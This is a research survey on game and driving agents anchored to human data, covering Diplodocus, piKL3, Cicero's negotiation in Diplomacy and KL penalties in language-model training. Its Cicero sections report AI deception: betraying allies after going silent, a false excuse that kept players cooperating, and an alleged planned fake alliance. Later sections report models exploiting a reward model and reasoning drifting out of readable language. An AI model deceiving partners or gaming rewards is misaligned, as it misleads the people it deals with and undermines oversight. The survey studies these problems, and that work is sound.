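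The researchers first put each agent in a pool with eight baseline agents and drew the seven players for each game at random. They then tested four of the agents with people. In both tests, an equal share among seven players is 14.3%. BRBot, one of the agents in the table, learned a best response to the imitation policy.

| Agent | Human data in training | Score in the agent pool | Score with people |
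|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting point and fixed anchor | 29% | 26% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting point and fixed anchor | 28% | 27% ± 4 |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and source of proposed orders | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Starting point and model of the other players | 18% | 23% ± 4 |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% ± 3 |

The pool scores have a standard error of one percentage point, so Diplodocus's lead there is not due to chance. But the pool may have favored Diplodocus, because five of the eight baseline agents also plan with DiL-piKL and so play much as Diplodocus predicts other players will.

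In another comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the agents the same search settings, so that the agents differed only in how they had trained. As training progressed, the researchers tracked each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, which plans with ordinary hedge and networks trained on human games. They also tracked how often the agent's policy network predicted the move a person had made. Diplodocus-High's score improved considerably while its predictions stayed accurate. DNVI and DORA did far worse on both measures.

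The accuracy figures describe the policy network before any search, so they show that Diplodocus kept a good model of human play, but not that it played like a human. It chooses its own orders at a low λ, where even a small gain in reward can outweigh the pull toward human play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, reports that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid.

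### Two hundred games with people

The tournament had 200 games, each with six people and one bot. Each of the four bots played 50 games. The 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts and came from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. They had five minutes per turn.

Bakhtin and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents and the countries they were assigned. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games.

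The scores in each game add up to 100%, so a strong bot leaves less for everyone else. The six people averaged about 12.2% each in games with Diplodocus-High and 14.5% in games with DORA.

Diplodocus-High and DORA differed by 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Diplodocus-High and BRBot differed by only 4 points, with a standard error of about 6. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

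The tournament also can't isolate the effect of the anchor. DORA had no human data, so Diplodocus might have beaten it only because Diplodocus started from human play. DNVI would have been the natural comparison, but it didn't play against people. The evidence that keeping the anchor matters comes from games between programs, where DNVI scored about half as much as Diplodocus.

### Practicing against an imitation of people

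BRBot trained like Diplodocus, except that one player in each game sought only reward (λ = 0) and the other six followed the imitation policy almost exactly. If that policy were a perfect copy of human play, this would be the ideal way to train an agent to play with people.

In practice, the imitation policy blunders more than people do, which distorts the position values BRBot learns. For example, Diplomacy players can form a stalemate line, a row of units that support each other so that an attacker can't get through. The line holds only if the defenders give accurate orders every turn. An imitation policy is likely to make a mistake eventually, so an agent that practices against it will overestimate the attacker's chances. In Diplodocus's training games, the other players also look for good moves, so Diplodocus learns more realistic values.

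The three experts who reviewed DORA's games also commented on BRBot, and their remarks fit this explanation. One wrote that it seemed to succeed mostly when its neighbors made severe mistakes. Another described it as "hyperactively trying to coordinate" with every other power at once, so they couldn't tell whom it would side with. A third noticed that it often gave nonsensical support orders, some of which seemed to invite other players to take its supply centers. BRBot may have learned these signals because they influenced the imitation policy, but Bakhtin and colleagues didn't test this.

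BRBot still scored well above an equal share. Ordinary players make mistakes, and an agent that has learned to exploit those mistakes can score well without being a good ally.

### The experts' preferred ally

Each expert saw seven games by each bot, one for each country. All three named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-Low and one chose Diplodocus-High.

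The experts agreed on little else. Diplodocus-Low's play was "exceptional" to one expert and "very weak" to the expert who preferred Diplodocus-High. One expert thought Diplodocus-High seemed to act only in its own interest, and another found that it kept proposing the same alliance to a player who had already rejected it.

One expert liked Diplodocus-Low as an ally partly because it was easy to predict what would make it change sides. "That's potentially exploitable", the expert added, "even with the strong tactics it has."

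The tournament gave people little chance to exploit the bot. Players knew that each game had one, but Bakhtin and colleagues didn't tell them which player it was, to keep them from ganging up on it. A person who noticed a weakness in one game couldn't easily find the same bot in the next. The organizers also paid players by the hour to discourage collusion, so winning brought no extra money. The results measure coordination and ordinary competition, but they don't show how Diplodocus would do against people who set out to exploit a bot they could identify.

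### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi has no opponents, so it tests coordination alone. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes an agent called piKL3, which uses human data in three steps:

1. It improves the model of human players. Two piKL planners, each anchored to an imitation policy, play 250,000 games with λ values averaging 1, 2, 5 or 10. A new network learns to imitate these games, so it can represent both average and strong players.
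2. A second network learns a best response to this model, with a small penalty (λ = 0.1) for departing from the original imitation policy.
3. During play, piKL searches for better moves while staying close to the second network (λ = 2). This is mainly to prevent serious mistakes in situations that never came up in training.

The researchers compared piKL3 with an agent trained as a plain best response to the imitation policy, much like BRBot. In training, a best response can find odd moves that make its simulated partner play better. A person seeing those moves may become confused or decide that the agent is playing nonsense.

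In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which. A game scored zero if the team lost all three lives, so the averages can't be compared with those from the other-play experiment.

| Human player | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
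|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 players | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The paper reports that piKL3 outperformed human experts by 2.6 points as a partner for this mixed group, but each average has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the evidence is fairly weak. The 0.45-point difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error.

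Experts did much better with each other than with either agent. The researchers suggest this is because serious players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. The agents learned from games on BoardGameArena, while many experts play elsewhere. An agent can therefore be close to human play in general but unfamiliar with a particular group's conventions.

In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and got perfect scores in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the plain best response. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.097 for the averages and 0.058 for perfect games).

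As in Diplomacy, the anchored agent did slightly better with people than a plain best response to an imitation policy, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Neither experiment tested each part of the method separately with people, so it's also unclear how much the anchor contributed.

### When human data is scarce

piKL3's anchor came from about 235,000 games. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, studied what happens with far fewer. They gave researchers 1,858 two-player Hanabi games and tested agents with human proxies, which are models that stand in for human partners.

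The proxies were trained through anchored self-play, using a private collection of 101,096 two-player games. An imitation policy trained on the same games scored zero in 11% to 18% of games with a copy of itself, depending on the version. With this large dataset, anchored self-play reduced that share to 0.1% or less. The proxies were modestly less human-like than the imitation policies, predicting 63% of human moves, which was 3 to 8 percentage points lower.

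It did much worse with the small public dataset. The table shows average scores with the two-player proxies and the cross-entropy error in predicting human moves (lower is better).

| Method | Human games used | Score with proxies | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to imitation | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
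| Anchored self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The imitation policy predicted people's moves best but played worst with the proxies. The best response to it played well with the proxies despite predicting people poorly. Staying close to human play on average is evidently not enough to play well in Hanabi, where a few misplayed cards can end the game with no points.

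Anchored self-play improved on both imitation and plain self-play, but off-belief learning did far better with no human data. People can often follow its literal hints without first agreeing on a code. The size of its lead depends on the implementation. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports scores of 19.70 and 14.92 for two versions of off-belief learning, each paired with a bot from the same challenge.

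The ranking also changed in three-player games, where anchored self-play averaged 14.03 points and the best response to imitation averaged 11.89. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the proxies with people, so all these scores depend on how well the proxies represent human partners.

### Driving among recorded people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers by adding a human anchor to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Training minimizes:

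(1 − λ) × PPO's usual loss + λ × D(human‖agent)

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from piKL's and mainly preserves common human actions. The anchor policy learned from only 30 minutes of driving, from 200 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Agents earned a point for reaching their destination, and the simulator removed them if they crashed or left the road.

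Cornelisse and Vinitsky then tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the agent controlled every car. In the other, the agent controlled one car while the rest repeated the recorded drivers' movements.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with recorded drivers | Reached destination among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
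| Anchored self-play | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Imitation | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

With recorded drivers, the anchor cut collisions by almost half. On the training scenes, the agents trained by plain self-play did worst when their route crossed at least one other, colliding in 40% to 65% of cases, while the anchored agents' collision rate stayed fairly steady. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched a sample of scenes and found that the anchored agents kept more distance from other cars. But these agents also left the road more often (9.3% compared with 7.0%), probably because they had picked up some of the imitation policy's mistakes.

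*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with a faster simulator and about 63 years' worth of self-play driving. The researchers counted collisions that were the agent's fault separately, since a recorded car can hit the agent from behind. In new scenes with recorded drivers, an anchor based on 30 minutes of human data lowered at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. More human data made little difference, with rates of 0.6% for three hours and 0.8% for 30 hours. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%, although it drove more like a human by a standard measure of realism.

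The remaining crashes were also less severe. The share with an impact speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, the share of trips completed without colliding or leaving the road was almost the same, at 96.7% for plain self-play and 96.8% with the 30-minute anchor. The anchored agents had fewer collisions but left the road more often (1.4% compared with 0.6%).

Some of the improvement may come from slower driving. The anchored agents took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the plain self-play agents. Plain self-play favored speed because rewards counted for less the later they came. Cornelisse and colleagues note that earlier researchers had produced realistic driving without human data by tuning nine reward terms, so an anchor is not the only way to get realistic driving, though it takes much less manual work.

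*SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large imitation model, but pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded paths during most of training, which makes it harder to tell how much the anchor contributed. Cornelisse and colleagues avoided this problem by having the agent control everyone on the road during self-play.

Their tests still used recorded drivers, who can't respond to an agent by braking, swerving or taking advantage of its caution. Agents trained directly against recorded drivers had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2% to 0.3% with those recordings, but 0.8% to 1.2% with copies of themselves. A low collision rate with recordings may overstate how well an agent would cope with drivers who react to it.

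*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did test agents with people who could react, but it used explicit norms instead of an anchor. In the game, a pedestrian and a driver approach the same crossing and adjust their speeds. The researchers studied 3,456 games between people and drew out three principles, including making it clear early who will go first. Agents that learned from a language model following these principles scored almost four times as much with people as the baseline agents. They also scored 43% higher than pairs of people, so an agent that copied average human play perfectly would have done worse.

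## How did Cicero negotiate in human language, and could people take advantage of it?

Diplodocus could signal its plans only through its orders. Cicero, which Meta introduced in the same year, played full-press Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately before each turn and agreements are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. These messages could help it coordinate with people, but people could also use them to mislead it.

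### From conversation to message

Cicero combines a planner, which chooses orders, with a language model, which writes messages. During a turn they work as follows:

1. A network trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board, recent orders and Cicero's own conversations. This network is the anchor policy, so what people write to Cicero changes the anchor.
2. For each of the other six players, Cicero runs DiL-piKL for just two players, itself and that one. The remaining five follow a policy learned through self-play that ignores messages.
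3. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders from these predictions. It gives more weight to combinations that fit together, because the other players may have made arrangements it can't see.
4. It chooses its own orders as a best response to the predictions, with a slight pull toward the anchor.
5. It picks the orders it would like the recipient to play. These are the best ones for Cicero among those that the recipient seems likely to play and that a person might plausibly discuss.
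6. The language model writes candidate messages to match both sets of orders, which together make up the intent.
7. Filters reject candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or give too much away.

Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest orders when time runs out.

Cicero plans for pairs of players because conversations are private. If Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France can't react to that message. A single calculation for all seven players would let France respond to a conversation it never saw.

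In step 4, Cicero chooses the set of orders a with the highest value of:

u(a) + λ × ln τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected score against the predicted orders, τ(a) is the probability of a under the anchor policy, and λ is 0.003. This is piKL's objective for a player that must put all its probability on one choice. The pull toward the anchor policy is weak. If the conversation makes one set of orders 20 times as likely as another under that policy, the more likely set gains an advantage of only 0.003 × ln 20 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points of the final score. Cicero will choose the less likely orders if their expected score is higher by more than that.

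When Cicero predicts other players' moves, it uses a range of λ values, most of them larger than the one it uses to choose its own orders. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) list six values between 0.001 and 0.3 in the paper's supplement, which Cicero adjusts for how uncertain the position is. People's messages therefore affect Cicero's predictions of their moves more than they affect its own orders.

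### Keeping reward away from the wording

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters. It was first trained on general internet text, then trained to predict 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. Its training did not include reinforcement learning.

Copies of Cicero played each other in training without exchanging messages. Self-play trained only the networks that propose orders and estimate the value of positions, and a fixed anchor based on human play limited how far the orders could drift. The anchor covered all seven players' orders jointly. If the humans playing France and Germany often attack a province together because they have talked about it, their orders show that pattern, and the anchor preserves it without the messages.

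Bakhtin and colleagues left conversations out of self-play because simulating them would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. This also meant that two copies of the agent could never reward each other for using a private code. Negotiation bots built by He and colleagues had separated strategy from wording in a similar way, and in Cicero the intent connects the two.

Human messages don't come with a record of what the sender intended. The orders players submitted are a poor guide to their intentions, because a player may have lied or changed their mind. Cicero's developers trained a model to predict orders from conversations, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They identified these turns by estimating how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was on the next turn.

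To label a message, Cicero's developers cut the conversation off at that point, added a line from each player saying they had entered the orders, and had the model predict those orders. On a small hand-labeled test set, the predictions included the orders discussed in the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

Two expert players, both among the paper's authors, then rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations without knowing which model had written them.

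| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the agent's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Cicero's messages stayed in human language, but they didn't always make sense. Its nonsense filters alone rejected 53% of candidate messages in live games, and some mistakes still got through. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move a unit to Venice and later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice".

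### Thanks for an agreement nobody made

Imitation creates a different problem when the model has to read messages as well as write them. Brown and colleagues show a position where an imitation policy playing England gives a 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway. Russia would much prefer it to go to Belgium, and writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the policy now gives an 85% probability to convoying the army to Belgium.

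In human games, people usually send such thanks only after an agreement, which leads to both the thanks and the move. The imitation policy learns only that the thanks and the move occur together, so a false thank-you affects it much like a real one.

The planner is harder to influence because its choice also depends on the expected score of each option. Suppose Norway keeps the remaining 15%. With λ at 0.003, the preference for Belgium adds only 0.003 × ln(85/15) ≈ 0.005 to its value. Cicero would still go to Norway if it expected to score more than about half a percentage point higher there. A false message can change the choice between two nearly equal options, but by Cicero's own estimates this lowers its expected score very little.

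Brown and colleagues write that planning "eliminates this weakness", which is a bit strong because the estimates can be wrong. The planner also considers only 35 sets of orders per player and uses the anchor to make the final selection, so a misleading message could push a good option off the list.

Games between programs provide a broader test. For each pairing of agents, Brown and colleagues ran 280 games with one copy of the first agent and six copies of the second. In some of these games, the single agent used a setting that made it send about four times as many messages.

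| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, more messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero without sending or reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |

The imitation agents acted friendlier toward anyone who sent them many messages, because players in their training data who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well. The content of the messages hardly seemed to matter. Cicero did slightly better against these agents with its nonsense filters off (35.8%), since more messages got through.

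Sending extra messages made no clear difference against six Ciceros. This is the best evidence that planning protects an agent from manipulation through talk. But the talkative agents only wrote more often and had not been trained to find the messages that would work best on Cicero.

### Would the sender gain by lying?

People can also lie about their own plans. Cicero predicts a sender's orders without trying to classify their messages as true or false. A promise makes the promised orders more likely under the anchor policy, and piKL then shifts probability toward orders that would benefit the sender more.

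piKL predicts that players are more likely to break a promise when they would gain by it. Suppose a neighbor promises not to attack, and the anchor policy gives a 90% chance that they will keep their word. If attacking would gain them nothing, piKL leaves the chance of an attack at 10%. If attacking would raise their expected score by 0.05, the chance rises to about 60%, averaged over the six values of λ and before any adjustment for uncertainty.

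Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, as France, is stuck in a fight with England and proposes that they both pull back. They compare three replies:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero gives an 85% chance that England will retreat, so it withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
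- England refuses because it doesn't trust France. Cicero gives about a 90% chance of an attack, keeps its armies on the coast and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh.
- England agrees, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

The third reply is a fairly crude trick, since the request would hurt France. The first could be a more dangerous lie, because England could send the same message while planning to stay in the Channel, and Cicero would respond by weakening its own coast. Cicero's protection depends on recognizing that England would gain by staying, and the lie can succeed if Cicero underestimates that gain.

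### When an honest message gives too much away

Cicero writes its messages to match the orders it plans to play. This makes coordination easier, but it can also warn an enemy. For example, a player about to attack Munich shouldn't discuss the attack with Germany, which could then defend the city.

The value-based filter deals with this by estimating the effect of each message before Cicero sends it:

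1. The language model produces eight candidate messages.
2. For each one, Cicero adds the message to the conversation and uses piKL to predict the recipient's orders again.
3. It calculates the expected score of its own planned orders against the new prediction.
4. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it removes the worst three and picks at random from the rest.

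The thresholds were meant to trigger the filter about 15% of the time. Because the recipient doesn't know Cicero's orders, the calculation includes their reaction to the message but not to the plan itself. Removing only the worst candidate messages puts less optimization pressure on the language than always sending the highest-scoring one would.

Experts compared messages that the filter had accepted and rejected in 127 scenarios. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The filter seems to help somewhat, although the test measured experts' opinions of the messages, not whether opponents could exploit them.

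In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra says that Cicero generally stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something else that would annoy them. The candidate messages were honest about the plan, and the filters rejected all of them, leaving it with nothing to send. The value-based filter removes only three of eight candidates, so other filters probably contributed.

After an unfriendly move, Cicero often started the next round of talks with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from human players, who often say it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, at least the first time, and many players kept cooperating. Cicero gained from the false statement even though it had not planned to lie.

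### Forty anonymous games

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share would have been 14.3%. Cicero ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

Talking helped Cicero coordinate with other players. If it had kept the orders it would have chosen before any messages, it would have exchanged support with another power for a move that went ahead 2.1 times per game. With its final orders, this happened 2.6 times per game, compared with 3.5 for human players.

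The games gave people little opportunity to find and exploit Cicero's weaknesses. The website mentioned that it took part in AI research, but players weren't told that a bot was in their game. They also couldn't see usernames, so, as with Diplodocus, they couldn't recognize the bot from one game to the next. Negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn, which also made mistakes less suspicious, since people in a hurry make them too. No message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing an AI, although one player voiced a suspicion in a chat afterwards.

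The developers didn't tell players that Cicero was a bot, partly because they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In earlier experiments without messages, several players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. Secrecy made the comparison with human players fairer, but it also meant the test lacked players who knew they were facing a bot, the people most likely to look for a way to exploit it.

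### When people knew they were playing a bot

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) told players in advance that they would face an AI. They ran 24 games. Each game had two to four people, with Cicero in the remaining seats, and turns lasted ten minutes. Players recorded their intended orders before negotiating. They also marked their own lies and any messages they received that they thought were lies.

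People got better at identifying Cicero as the game went on. Their F-score, which combines the share of bots they found with the share of their guesses that were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game.

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so players only as good as its human opponents would have won about 14 games from those seats. Cicero's advantage was especially large when playing Austria, where it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers, compared with 1.0 for people. When playing Italy, it averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

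People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their 5,151 messages to Cicero as lies, or 5.3%, compared with 45 of 2,276 messages to other people, or 2.0%. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

Cicero was also harder to persuade. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

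| Sender and recipient | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

This fits how the planner works, since Cicero acts on a suggestion only if it looks worthwhile. But resistance to persuasion can make an agent a frustrating ally. In 52% of survey responses, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for plans with other people.

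These games test deliberate exploitation better than the anonymous league does, and people did not find a reliable way to win. But they were outnumbered in most games, usually by several Ciceros, and played for three hours under time pressure. A group that could study one Cicero over many games might do better.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". But *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) calls Cicero "an expert liar" that betrayed other players and planned a fake alliance in advance. The paper defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth.

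An article in The Conversation describes a game from Meta's own data in which Cicero, playing France, approached Germany with a plan to trick England into leaving itself open to invasion. The article also quotes Meta's claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. That claim is hard to defend, since Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, describes it going silent before backstabbing players.

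The claim that Cicero was "largely honest" has better support. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare the moves players promised with the orders they submitted. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, because only about half of the software's flags were correct and it couldn't detect false promises of alliance.

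The players, however, thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But they were poor judges, correctly identifying only five lies among the 2,276 messages between people.

Part of the disagreement comes from which statements Cicero's design ties to its plans. The planner ties a message to the orders Cicero intends to play on the current turn, but Cicero may change those orders after the next message without telling anyone. The intent also includes orders for later turns, which come from a model that imitates people. When Cicero promises a long alliance, it has no long-term plan to keep or break the promise. The intent does not cover excuses about past turns.

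The charge that Cicero planned a fake alliance in advance is difficult to assess. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's orders and did not model how they might affect a relationship later. It could still make friendly promises because people do, then attack when that became worth more. To the other player, this would look much like a planned betrayal and do the same damage.

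In a report by Neuroscience News, Park says AI deception generally arises because a deceptive strategy turned out to be the best way to do well at the training task. This only partly fits Cicero, because its language model learned to write by imitating people, including people who lied, and was never rewarded for winning. Reward played a role only later, when Cicero chose its orders and filtered out messages likely to hurt its results. Facebook's earlier negotiation bots had also misled people in ordinary English.

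### Detecting a deceptive offer

Making agreements binding can reduce the risk of broken promises. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) does this by giving Diplomacy agents a protocol for negotiating contracts. In the standard game, players have to judge for themselves whether an offer is genuine.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value estimates to help with this. Suppose a sender asks a recipient to play certain orders and promises to play certain orders in return. Their method calculates three quantities:

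- Bait: how much the recipient would gain by following the request if the sender keeps the promise.
- Switch: how much worse off the recipient would be, after following the request, if the sender breaks the promise.
- Edge: how much the sender would gain if the recipient follows the request while the sender plays other orders.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies, the network correctly flagged 19 of the lies (24%) and wrongly flagged one other message. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, so more than 90% of the messages it flagged were not lies.

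Most of the lies the value-based method missed contained no specific proposal it could analyze. A false declaration of friendship, for example, has no orders to evaluate. On a larger set of games that included Cicero, the method flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of its warnings. Wongkamjan and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether such warnings help people during a game.

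*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies agents playing the hidden-role game Among Us, cites earlier findings that reasoning models are often very good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception.

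## Does a KL penalty keep large language models in human language, and what does it cost?

Cicero's developers kept its language model close to human writing by never training it for reward. Most developers of large language models do use reward, and many have added a KL penalty to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. If that starting point stays fixed, the penalty should, in theory, protect human wording that reward neither favors nor discourages. But several recent training recipes have dropped the penalty, and one well-known model began mixing languages even with it in place.

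### From preferences to checkable answers

Developers first adopted the penalty widely for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the training reward also includes a KL penalty:

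training reward = reward-model score − β × ln( π(response) / π_ref(response) )

Here π is the model in training, and the anchor policy is π_ref, a reference model that is usually a frozen copy from before this stage. β plays the same role as λ in piKL. The average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is D(π‖π_ref), the same direction of KL divergence that piKL uses. KL penalties were already in use for dialogue. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) gives Cicero and a 2019 paper by Jaques and colleagues as examples of penalties that keep language close to human writing.

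Without some limit, a model may learn to produce text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Sullivan and Koller mention earlier experiments in which models learned to repeat a single token because a sentiment classifier gave it a high score.

As with piKL, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's probability under the anchor by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their relative odds from the anchor. If a plain English solution and a garbled one both lead to the right answer, and the plain one is 99 times as likely under the anchor, it stays 99 times as likely. Without the penalty, training could change that ratio.

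Reasoning models usually train on problems with checkable answers, so they don't need a reward model. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Its original formula subtracts a KL penalty, but *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

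Other recipes drop the penalty for different reasons. *TACLer* (2026) does so to "unlock the full potential" of the model. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), the model has to learn to stop reasoning early on easy questions, which the starting model rarely does, so the penalty would work against the training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because two GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the model and a reference copy.

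Some recent work still uses a KL penalty. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keeps one with a fixed reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when reward came only at the end of a task, but its models were trained from scratch and the penalty tied them to their own recent behavior. That penalty stabilized training but did not keep the models close to human language.

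*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting advice. It finds that without a KL penalty, a model's responses become less and less varied. The penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. It helps an already capable model generalize, but can hold back a weak one.

These arguments concern accuracy, variety, stability and memory rather than readability. *DAPO* does report that very long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words. It gives long responses more weight in training so that reward can suppress these patterns more effectively. A model trained with the full recipe scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a DeepSeek model that started from the same base model and was trained with a KL penalty. *DAPO* made several other changes, and its breakdown of the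 gains has no separate figure for removing the penalty.

### English and Chinese in one solution

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO and no human examples of reasoning. The model earned reward for correct answers and for marking which part of its output was reasoning and which was the answer. Its accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one response.

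This happened despite a KL penalty, but β was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 such stages. If each stage had reached the ideal solution described above, the combined effect would have been the same as keeping the original reference model throughout with β about 26 times smaller, or roughly 0.00004.

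Updating the reference model during training also makes accidental changes permanent. If the model starts mixing languages slightly more often by chance, a penalty tied to a fixed reference pulls it back. Once the developers update the reference, the new habit becomes the standard for the next stage. The penalty then limits how fast the model drifts, but not how far. This may have contributed to the mixing, although mixed-language reasoning may also have earned slightly more reward.

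For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for using one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The developers tested this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. The developers accepted this small loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

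The language reward only counts words and doesn't measure whether they keep their meanings, so a solution that consistently swapped "cup" and "key" would still get the full language reward. The reward also didn't remove every kind of mixing. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that the finished model may reason and answer in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

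### Drift without a partner

Unlike the negotiation bots, which drifted while talking to each other, R1-Zero had no partner, and it could earn reward even if nobody understood its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller set out to prove that rewarding correct answers is enough to allow drift in this single-agent setting, and to find out when it happens.

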